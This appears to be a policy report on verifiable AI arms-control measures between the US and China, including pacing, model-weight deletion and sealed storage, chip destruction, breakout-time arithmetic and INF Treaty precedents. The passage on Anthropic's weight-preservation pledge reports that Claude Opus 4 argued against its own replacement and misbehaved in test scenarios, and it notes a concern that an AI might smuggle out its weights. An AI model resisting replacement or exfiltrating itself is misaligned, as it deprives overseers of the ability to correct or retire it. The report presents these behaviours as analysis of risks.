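A company that resumes a paused training run can regain the capability it gave up, but it can't recover the lost time. If it was two months ahead of its rival and paused alone for two months, it may have no lead when it resumes. If both companies pause, the lead survives, but a long pause can create an overhang, meaning capability that builds up unused and becomes available all at once when the restriction ends. For instance, chip factories would keep producing, so the first training run after the pause could be much larger than the last one before it.

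### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They feared that AI systems would soon do most AI research and that progress would become too fast to oversee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September. That month OpenAI promised in a policy statement to advocate international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop".

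In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Instead of a pause, he proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working within the companies, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI systems. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

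A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year in which each model helps to build its successor, and a 60-day wait at most six. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected these steps to cost much.

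David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would suit it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", although the heads of OpenAI and other competitors had supported the general idea of pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects from the other side that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

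A wait is also harder to see from outside than almost any other restraint, because a company can use a model in its own research without telling anyone. Evaluators with an employee's access could check, and Anthropic has begun to work with some, but Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators whom an American company had invited in. If only American companies had to wait, each wait would use up part of a lead that Chan put at "several months or more". Amodei's answer is to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls. Beijing may be reluctant to accept that combination, since it has objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up.

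A law would be harder to undo than a company policy, since Congress would have to repeal it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests a more conditional version, in which the government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move people and chips to safety research or to applications of existing models. This would avoid slowing anyone down for a danger that may never arrive. However, the government would need to know when a company had crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave up a similar scheme partly because it could not tell, and two rival governments would find this even harder to judge.

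### The US-China talks

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 and established one at their Washington summit in September, where they also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions a limit on training, chips or models. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

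The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised one in November. Bessent expected the exchange to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

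Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. Outsiders could hardly detect a breach, because they cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. AsiaOne's report mentions no separate session of the dialogue, and it remains unclear whether the promised November round took place. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

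Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the incident channel is easily achievable but expects that "little will change" in the competition itself. The record of past hotlines between the two countries is not encouraging. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Setting up the channel also requires far too little sacrifice to be a credible signal of good intent.

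Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees an advantage in how little the channel requires. He told the same reporters that the two sides don't have to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis arrives.

The talks are very weak evidence of either side's intentions, but they could produce some of what a more demanding agreement would need, such as named contacts, a shared definition of a serious incident and common ways to test models. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would take time to develop even if both leaders wanted a deal tomorrow. The dialogue has not visibly produced any of this yet.

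Even a promise that is easy to keep can be informative if a state breaks it. Answering an alert takes a government very little effort, so if Washington or Beijing ignored one during a serious incident, the other would have good reason not to risk anything larger.

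## Deleting model weights

A government that wanted to offer more than a pause could have its companies delete their most capable models. Deletion is final only if no copy survives, and because weights can be copied perfectly, proving to a rival that one copy is gone doesn't prove that there are no others.

A copy of a model's weights is easy to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A company that serves such a model may have copies in several data centres, along with backups, versions saved during training and variants adapted for particular uses. An inspector who counts chips can check the total against the factory's sales records, but copies of a file leave no such record.

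### Proving that a device is empty

Cryptographers can at least prove that a particular device has kept nothing. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method for cheap devices such as sensors, whose operators want to be sure they have removed malicious software. The verifier sends the device a string of random data exactly as long as the device's writable memory. The device overwrites everything it holds with the string, then sends the string back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns the whole string had no room left for anything else.

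Sending everything back is slow, so the device can instead reply with a short code computed from the random data, using the last bits it receives as the key. The device cannot start the calculation until those bits arrive, so it must store all the rest first.

The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. Those assumptions are reasonable when the owner wants the malicious software gone. Under an AI agreement, however, the owner is the suspect and could add hidden memory. Perito and Tsudik remark that software checks cannot, in general, work against someone who modifies the hardware.

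Outside help is easier to deal with. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three methods that remain secure even if the device has an accomplice elsewhere. The methods time the messages so closely that a distant accomplice would answer too late. However, they no longer guarantee that the whole memory has been erased. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives the example of a device with 8 kilobytes of memory, where 71 timed exchanges show that 90 per cent of the memory is empty, with a one in a thousand chance of being fooled. If the same share applied to a server with 20 terabytes of storage, the remaining tenth could hold the entire two-terabyte model.

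Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven methods for proving erasure on three small devices, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. Data centres hold far more. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, a verifier could fill a 20-terabyte server with random data in about 27 minutes, but an archive of a million terabytes would take two and a half years, or nine days with a hundred such connections. The methods also aren't designed to prevent forensic recovery of old data. Shredding the drives in front of inspectors would be simpler, and drives are cheap compared with AI chips. But neither shredding nor an erasure proof would show that there is no copy elsewhere.

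### Records of where a model has run

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how chips could keep a ledger of the models they run. Whenever someone loaded a model, the chip would record the time and the model's fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. Inspectors could then compare the ledger with a registry of permitted models. Banning only the deleted model's fingerprint would not be enough, because a slightly altered copy would have a different one.

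It is unclear how well such a ledger could be secured. It would rely on a secret key inside the chip, and a state that extracted the key could forge entries. The ledger would also need tamper-resistant memory that keeps its contents without power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says this memory still requires research. Harack and colleagues suggest a check that relies less on the key. A neutral system would send a chip unannounced questions that it could answer within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model was already in its memory. Loading a model takes seconds or longer, so a chip running something else would answer late. Nobody has yet designed suitable questions.

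Even a perfect ledger would record only where a model had run. It would not show a copy stored on a drive in a safe, or anything that happened before the chips began keeping records. It could establish that nobody had used a hidden copy on the monitored chips, which would be valuable because a stored model does nothing until someone runs it.

But running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of a few dozen advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, but they are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and a state could run a hidden model at a far smaller scale.

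Three of the six layers rely on people instead of hardware: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and espionage. These could uncover a hidden copy, but Baker and colleagues point out that the success of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a report that year is about 95 per cent for a secret training project with 300 staff, but only 3 per cent for a copy that three people know about.

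### What it takes to train the model again

A state that honestly deletes every copy of a model's weights can still train the model again, so the permanence of deletion depends on how expensive retraining is. The training data and code would survive unless the agreement covered them too, and the engineers would remember what had worked, so they would not have to repeat the experiments that led to the final run. If they had kept a version saved late in training, they would need to redo only the last part.

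Suppose, as an invented example, that the original training run used 100,000 chips for 90 days. A year later, if better methods have halved the computation required and newer chips are twice as fast, the same number of chips could repeat it in about 23 days. After another year of equal progress, it would take less than six days. But if the state had only 10,000 of the original chips and no better methods, it would need 900 days. Deletion therefore sets a state back by weeks if it keeps its chips, and by years if it loses most of them.

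Deleting a model's weights has some value even if the state could retrain the model in a few weeks. A state that has kept its weights can break a pause and use the model the same day, while one that has deleted them must first carry out a large training run, which its rival is more likely to detect.

A company could also preserve much of a model's capability by recording enough of its answers before deletion to distil a successor later. Harack and colleagues expect distillation to be very hard for inspectors to detect, because the successor's training might use ordinary methods and an ordinary amount of computing. Proving that none of the training data came from another model might require tracking everything that every large model produces, which they consider probably infeasible.

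A state that deleted its newest closed model could further limit its loss by downloading the best open model the same day. It would then fall back by roughly the gap between closed and open models. Chan's estimate that American companies lead by "several months or more" is a rough measure of that gap, since many leading Chinese companies publish their weights.

### Publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights is much closer to irreversible than deleting them, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. It also rules out deletion as a later concession, because neither state can usefully offer to delete a model that anyone can download.

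A deal may therefore need to prevent publication first. A company can always publish later, and waiting is especially useful because tests before release reveal only some of what a model can do. Harack and colleagues note that users often keep discovering new abilities for months after release.

A ban on publishing model weights would itself be a reversible commitment, since a company could break it within hours. But the breach would be public, so the two governments could start the ban with almost no inspection. They would still have trouble assigning blame if weights appeared online anonymously, because a thief might have published them without the accused government's knowledge.

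The ban would hurt China more, since more of its leading companies publish their weights, and Beijing would probably want something in return. Researchers and small firms everywhere would lose models that they can study and adapt without permission. Governments could limit these harms by banning publication only above an agreed level of capability, or by delaying it for a year or two. A delay would work better for protecting a commercial lead than for preventing misuse. A published model loses its competitive value as newer ones appear, but one that can help someone make a weapon can still do so years later.

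### Deletion orders and preservation pledges

American regulators have already made companies delete models, though to protect consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) created the remedy in 2019, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete data it had collected from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from that data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee (2025) counts at least nine further FTC settlements that used the remedy.

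The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which made a photo app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had built from them. The company had 90 days to delete the models and reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In a settlement over a weight-loss app for children, the FTC asked for a sworn statement under penalty of perjury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022).

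Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, gave similar assurances in April 2026. It certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos it received from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that the company did not say how long it had used the models, and that derived versions might survive elsewhere.

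In all three cases, the company itself vouched for the deletion. That may be enough within one country, where a false statement can lead to prosecution and a court can demand records and testimony. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has such power over laboratories in the other's country.

Some legal scholars doubt that deletion is a good remedy even in domestic law. Lee argues that because many firms supply parts of an AI system or depend on it, destroying a model can harm bystanders while doing little to the wrongdoer. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) thinks deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI. The same objection could apply to a treaty that requires deletion, since a model that alarms a rival government may also have millions of ordinary users.

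In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model that it releases or uses significantly in its own work, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants researchers to be able to study old models, and knows that some users are attached to them. It also hopes that models will be less inclined to resist retirement if their weights are preserved. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when it had no other option, misbehaved in ways that worried the company. More speculatively, Anthropic adds that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

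The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects that a company may discover a model's most dangerous abilities only after release. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. He also argues that if a company has to set policy to avoid provoking a model, it should never have deployed that model.

A treaty that required deletion would force Anthropic to break its promise to keep its models' weights. The company did not promise to keep running the models, so sealed storage would satisfy both the promise and a ban on using them. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

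### Sealing the weights first

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They want inspectors to be able to follow everything a working model does, but a similar arrangement could guard a model that nobody is running. Harack and colleagues describe a technique, also meant for other purposes, in which both parties encrypt the same data. If two states each encrypted a model with their own key, neither could open it alone.

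Inspectors would first check that the file going into storage had the same fingerprint as the model in service, so that the company could not hand over a worthless file. They would then watch both sides encrypt it, and the company would erase its working copies. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and a guarded vault needs much less new technology than a ledger on every chip.

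Sealed storage is no better than deletion at ruling out a hidden copy, but it does more to protect the side that keeps its word. Suppose A and B both agree to delete their best models, and B secretly keeps a copy. When A finds out, B has a working model and A needs 90 days to train a new one. If A had put its model in storage instead, A could have had it running again within hours.

This protection depends on who can open the vault. If A needs B's key, B can cheat and then refuse to hand it over, leaving A no better off than if it had deleted the model. A third country could hold spare keys and release them after a violation, but it would have to decide whose accusation to believe. Or each state could store its own models at home behind cameras and seals. It could break the seals at any time, but its rival would notice. Governments would probably accept this more readily, but a cheater would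 have its model back within hours.

Stored weights also remain potentially dangerous, and a vault holding both countries' best models would attract thieves. If a model is clearly too dangerous to keep, its owner has good reason to delete it even if the rival can't verify the deletion, because a deleted copy can't be stolen. For other models, a commenter on Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping the weights offline for safety researchers to study, with a fixed date for permanent deletion. Negotiators could schedule the deletion for after the first large cuts in chips, when retraining would take years instead of weeks.

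## Destroying chips and dismantling data centres

How quickly a state could retrain a deleted model depends on how many chips it still has and how soon it could get more. It can give up chips in several ways, which take anywhere from a few hours to many years to reverse.

### Reversal times for hardware

The table assumes the state can buy whatever it needs. The times for destroyed chips and dismantled data centres are based on recent, mostly American construction projects. The other times are rough estimates.

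| Step | Reversal time | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a data centre | Hours to days | Restart and test the machines |
| Seal the idle machines | Hours to days | Break the seals in front of the inspectors' cameras, then restart |
| Move chips to monitored sites | Days if the sites are at home; unpredictable if they are abroad | Expel the inspectors, or persuade the host country to return the chips |
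| Destroy chips but keep the buildings | Up to about five months, plus the wait for new chips | Buy chips and install them |
| Dismantle data centres | One to four years | Build new ones and fill them |
| Close chip factories | Probably many years | Rebuild the factories and their supply chain |

Sealing chips barely slows a restart, but it ensures that the rival finds out about it. In the simplest version that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leaves. They also mention an enclosure that would destroy the chip inside if it detected tampering, which would make sealing much harder to reverse. They think engineers could design and test one form of such secure hardware in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Owners would worry about false alarms and about a rival triggering the mechanism on purpose.

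A state could also keep its chips running but limit the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still run models that answer customers' questions, but the groups could not efficiently work together on a large training run. Technicians might restore the connections within days, but the inspectors would notice.

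When a government moves its chips to monitored sites, the location of those sites affects who controls the reversal. The government can seize sites on its own territory and use the chips almost at once, but it needs the host's consent if the sites are in a third country. The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, keeps chips at monitored sites so that existing AI services can continue, while Plan A would put computing power within the rival's reach.

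A state that destroys its chips but keeps its data centre buildings can recover fairly quickly if someone will sell it new chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a new data centre will start up 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A building that had kept its power and cooling equipment would probably need less time. Epoch AI also estimates that an H100, the Nvidia chip that many analysts use as a standard, cost about $26,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost about $2.6 billion before the servers and cabling.

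Dismantling the building as well as destroying the chips adds a year or more to the time needed to rebuild. Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years (GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers*, 2026), and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). Servers account for most of the total cost of owning it, so the chips are more expensive to replace than the building, although the building takes longer.

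China's experience suggests how long a country would need to build its own AI chip factories without foreign help. The United States put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, on an export blacklist in 2019. Even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A country that had closed working factories would recover faster, since it would still have experienced engineers, at least for a few years.

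Neither the United States nor China can simply offer to close the most important AI chip factories, because they are in Taiwan. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC also makes chips for smartphones, so closing its factories would hurt many other industries. A narrower halt could target the specialised memory in AI chips and the packaging step that joins it to the processor. The four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 per cent by value of the world's supply of both in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

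### How fast factories replace chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). If that growth has been steady, companies sold about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and will sell about 30 million in 2026. Shipments of Google's own chips alone came to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

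If every government had destroyed every AI chip in its territory on 1 January 2026 but left the chip factories open, the factories would, at this rate of growth, have replaced all the lost computing power by early October. Destroying 100,000 H100s would offset little more than a day of the factories' output.

Closing chip factories without destroying any chips would have little effect at first and a large one later. Epoch AI estimates that chips probably last three to six years, so the world's stock would gradually wear out. Chips in storage might last longer, which is a reason to let a state keep using some of them for permitted work.

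### The breakout arithmetic

Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Suppose the forbidden model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it lists, though newer models may have used more. Suppose also that each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. An H100 can in theory do about five times as many in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. The assumed rate is lower because training often needs more precision and chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

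A state with 100,000 chips can perform 4×10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 10,000 chips, the run takes ten times as long, so destroying nine-tenths of the chips appears to delay the run's completion by about seven years.

But researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computation. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the state can use every improvement as soon as it appears, even mid-run. After T years, it will have made as much progress as it would have in (3ᵀ − 1)/ln 3 years with the original algorithms. The last column gives the T at which this equals the original length of the run.

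| Chips | Time with no progress | Time if efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 28 days |
| 100,000 | 289 days | About 7 months |
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 4.1 years |

Cutting the stock from 100,000 chips to 10,000 now gains only a year and a half. Cutting it further to 1,000 gains just two more years, because at this rate algorithms become ten times as efficient in about 2.1 years.

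The calculation overstates the violator's speed because it assumes that engineers can adopt every new method in the middle of a training run, which they usually can't. If a state with 10,000 chips had to choose its methods at the start of the run, it would finish soonest by waiting nearly two years for better algorithms and then training for 11 months, which would still take less than three years in total.

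Destroying chips therefore loses much of its effect unless the agreement also limits research. If such limits held the yearly gain to 1.3-fold, 10,000 chips would need 4.3 years instead of 2.1. Destroying chips would slow research somewhat, since researchers need them for experiments, but researchers could still use anything others published. Inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips, because a small team can work on a better algorithm in an ordinary office. A ban on publishing efficient training methods would be easier to enforce, and would at least stop a violator from learning them from published work.

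Current stocks are far larger than those in the last three rows. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and could finish the run in 26 days. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, which suggests an American stock of roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The United States would have had to give up more than 99 per cent of that stock for the run to take 289 days.

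### Setting a pause by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal, published shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in Washington, would base an AI pause on breakout time, as the Iran deal did for nuclear weapons. The parties would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded violator would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning systems that can improve themselves without human involvement or can help someone carry out a biological attack.

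The target is long because estimates of the breakout time are so uncertain. If negotiators aim for three years and the real breakout time is one, governments still have a year to notice a violation and respond. The same proportional error with a one-year target would leave them only four months.

Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips. In the proposal's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as permitting nothing stronger than Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The proposal also includes destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If someone later leaked a more efficient training method, a supervising authority might order the deletion of the strongest permitted model. If someone published a model above the limit, the authority would reduce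 the number of chips anyone could hold.

This is a better basis for a pause than a fixed limit on the size of training runs, because algorithms improve and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore produces a stronger model each year. But negotiators would need to know how far a permitted model is from a dangerous one, and no test measures this. With uranium, inspectors can weigh the material and calculate how much more work a bomb would take. The exchange between GPT-6 and Fable 5.0 is fair only if starting from GPT-6 halves the computation that a violator still needs, which nobody has measured.

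Deleting the strongest models would also contribute less than the proposal implies. Its author thinks that AI able to improve itself without human help is one to two years away, and that published models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. A violator could start from the published models, so deleting every stronger model would raise the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months, which only partly meets the target. A violator working in secret would probably be slower than today's companies, but it might also have kept a copy of the weights, and if it still had most of its chips, it could retrain a deleted model in weeks. The agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on limits on chips.

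Winning support for the proposal in Washington would be hard, since every model it lists for destruction is American. The authority could relax the limits if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, but companies would still have to retrain the deleted models and replace any chips they had destroyed.

### Witnessing the destruction

Unlike a file of weights, a chip cannot be copied, so inspectors who watch one being shredded can be certain it is gone. They would first need to check that it was genuine and working, because a state might hand over broken or outdated chips and keep the good ones. Inspectors could test a random sample instead of every chip. If 300 randomly chosen chips all passed, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the consignment were fake or broken. They would also need to record each chip's type, since computing power varies between types.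 Google's TPUv7, for example, has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100.

Destroying chips would reveal little to inspectors about a state's models, because a chip's working memory loses its contents when the power is off. The destruction could also easily be split into small steps. A single shredder running day and night and destroying one chip every ten seconds would need nearly four months to destroy a million, so two states could proceed in parallel and stop if either fell behind.

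Witnessed destruction shows only that the declared chips are gone, and a state might not have declared them all. China, for example, probably has many chips that American companies never knowingly sold there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. These figures combine an estimate based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains with another based on the number and size of dealers in China's grey market. The estimated range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

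At the speed assumed above, 660,000 H100-equivalents could finish the 10²⁷ FLOP run in 44 days. Because selling these chips is legal in China, Beijing may know where many of them are and could declare them. But Washington would not have complete sales records to check the declaration against. Even where records exist, inspectors may not find all the chips. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

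A violator would have to house and power its hidden chips. Each draws about a kilowatt, and the servers and cooling roughly double that, so 660,000 chips would need about 1.3 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide in one place. But 10,000 chips would need only about 20 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart also warn that advances in distributed training will let many separate data centres work as one, so they would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings. Epoch AI's database, which uses satellite images and permits, covers only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, even though most owners are not trying to hide their data centres.

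Hidden chips also become more important as declared stocks shrink. If two states have declared a million chips each, a secret 100,000 gives one of them 10 per cent more than the other. If both have cut their declared stocks to 10,000, the same secret 100,000 gives it 11 times as many. Inspectors should therefore locate as many chips as possible before either side makes deep cuts. They could start by monitoring factories, so that no new chips go missing while the older, untraced ones wear out.

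### Who would lose more

The United States would have far more chips to destroy than China. About 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, counting chips made there. This suggests that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 14 million in the United States.

Cutting both countries' chip stocks by the same percentage would lengthen the American head start. If each country put all its chips into a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the United States would take about two days and China about two weeks. After each had destroyed 90 per cent of its chips, the United States would take about three weeks and China nearly five months. The American head start would grow from less than two weeks to about four months, although the ratio between the two countries' times would stay the same. China would probably prefer an equal ceiling on chips,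 which would give both countries the same breakout time but require the United States to destroy many more chips.

Under an equal ceiling, the United States could rebuild its stock of chips much faster than China. If each country kept the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and later wanted a million, each would need another 900,000. American companies would receive that many in about two weeks if they continued to get 72 per cent of the world's output, although installation would take longer. At Huawei's planned rate of 750,000 chips a year, China would need more than 14 months even if Huawei's chips were as powerful as H100s, and they are less powerful.

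China would also pay more for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of a Chinese data centre with 81,000 H100-equivalents at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at the much larger American site at New Carlisle.

China could therefore lose more from an equal ceiling, even though the United States would destroy more chips. If the United States could rebuild in months and China could not, it would be as if China had destroyed its chips while the United States had only switched its data centres off. China would have good reason to demand limits on new chips before it destroyed its existing ones.

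The American advantage depends on TSMC, which is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany but still has most of its facilities in Taiwan. If a war or blockade closed the factories in Taiwan, American companies would lose their main source of new chips. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, so the United States would have the longer reversal time until other factories could take over, and might regret having destroyed the larger stock of chips.

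## Missiles, launchers and plutonium in US-Russian arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union could trade hard-to-undo steps on more even terms than the United States and China could today. Each built its own missiles, so neither needed a foreign supplier to replace what it destroyed. Between 1988 and 1991 they eliminated 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. Their later agreements required less destruction, and two of them led to disputes about what counts as irreversible.

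### How the INF Treaty worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* traces the deal to 1979, when the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO offered talks but also planned to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983. In 1981 President Reagan offered to give up those missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Moscow refused, and agreed to eliminate both sides' missiles only in 1987, when American missiles were already in place.

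The two sides ended up equal after making unequal cuts. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The treaty set separate timetables for two classes of missile. For those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres, the owner had 90 days to move all deployed missiles to elimination sites and 18 months to destroy the whole class. Moving the missiles was easy to reverse, but it quickly took them out of service and put them where inspectors could count them. Destroying them, which was slower and irreversible, came afterwards.

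The treaty set a ceiling on longer-range missiles after 29 months and required their complete elimination after three years. Under the ceiling, each side could have missiles carrying up to 200 warheads, with at most 180 on deployed missiles. That allowed 60 deployed SS-20s or 180 American missiles with one warhead each. The share of ballistic missiles in the remaining American force could not rise, so the United States could not scrap its slower cruise missiles first and keep its ballistic missiles until last.

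These rules made the last step small and equal for both sides. A government that refused to take it would have kept 200 warheads of this type. Each country had more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range forces at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), so cheating at the end would have gained very little. Two states giving up most of their AI chips would have no such reserve.

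### Cutting where there is no joint

The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, which FAS has put online, gives instructions for each type of weapon. Crews burned or blew up the rocket stages of the Pershing II and the SS-20, then crushed what was left. They cut cruise missiles lengthwise. They had to cut launchers "at locations that are not assembly joints", because a launcher taken apart at its joints could be reassembled.

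The protocol required crews to cut at least 78 centimetres off the chassis of the SS-20's launch vehicle, behind the rear axle. A later treaty used the same measure, which made the chassis too short to support a mobile missile, according to the Congressional Research Service. The cut left most of the vehicle intact. A similarly narrow measure would suit AI chips because they have many permitted uses, but the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest would be much easier to reverse than a cut chassis.

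Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them during the first six months. It had to ignite every stage and wait six hours between launches. It could not collect test data or use the missiles as targets for interceptors, which kept the launches from serving as flight tests.

A country could remove a missile's warhead and guidance system before destroying the missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, points out that the country could then put the warhead on a weapon the treaty didn't cover. This was like destroying AI chips but keeping the model weights.

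Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the eliminations, visited closed bases and could inspect declared sites at short notice. Americans also monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years, because the treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep making a missile with a stage that looked like a banned one. Soviet inspectors had a similar right at the American plant that had made the Pershing's motors.

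Even these definitions led to a grievance. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy its SS-23, although it said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. The Americans took the agreement as an admission that the range was longer, and continued to plan a new missile for Europe with a range of 450 kilometres, which the treaty allowed. Gorbachev complained to Secretary of State James Baker in May 1989, but by then the Soviet Union had committed to scrapping the SS-23, which it might otherwise have traded.

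### Why destruction did not save the treaty

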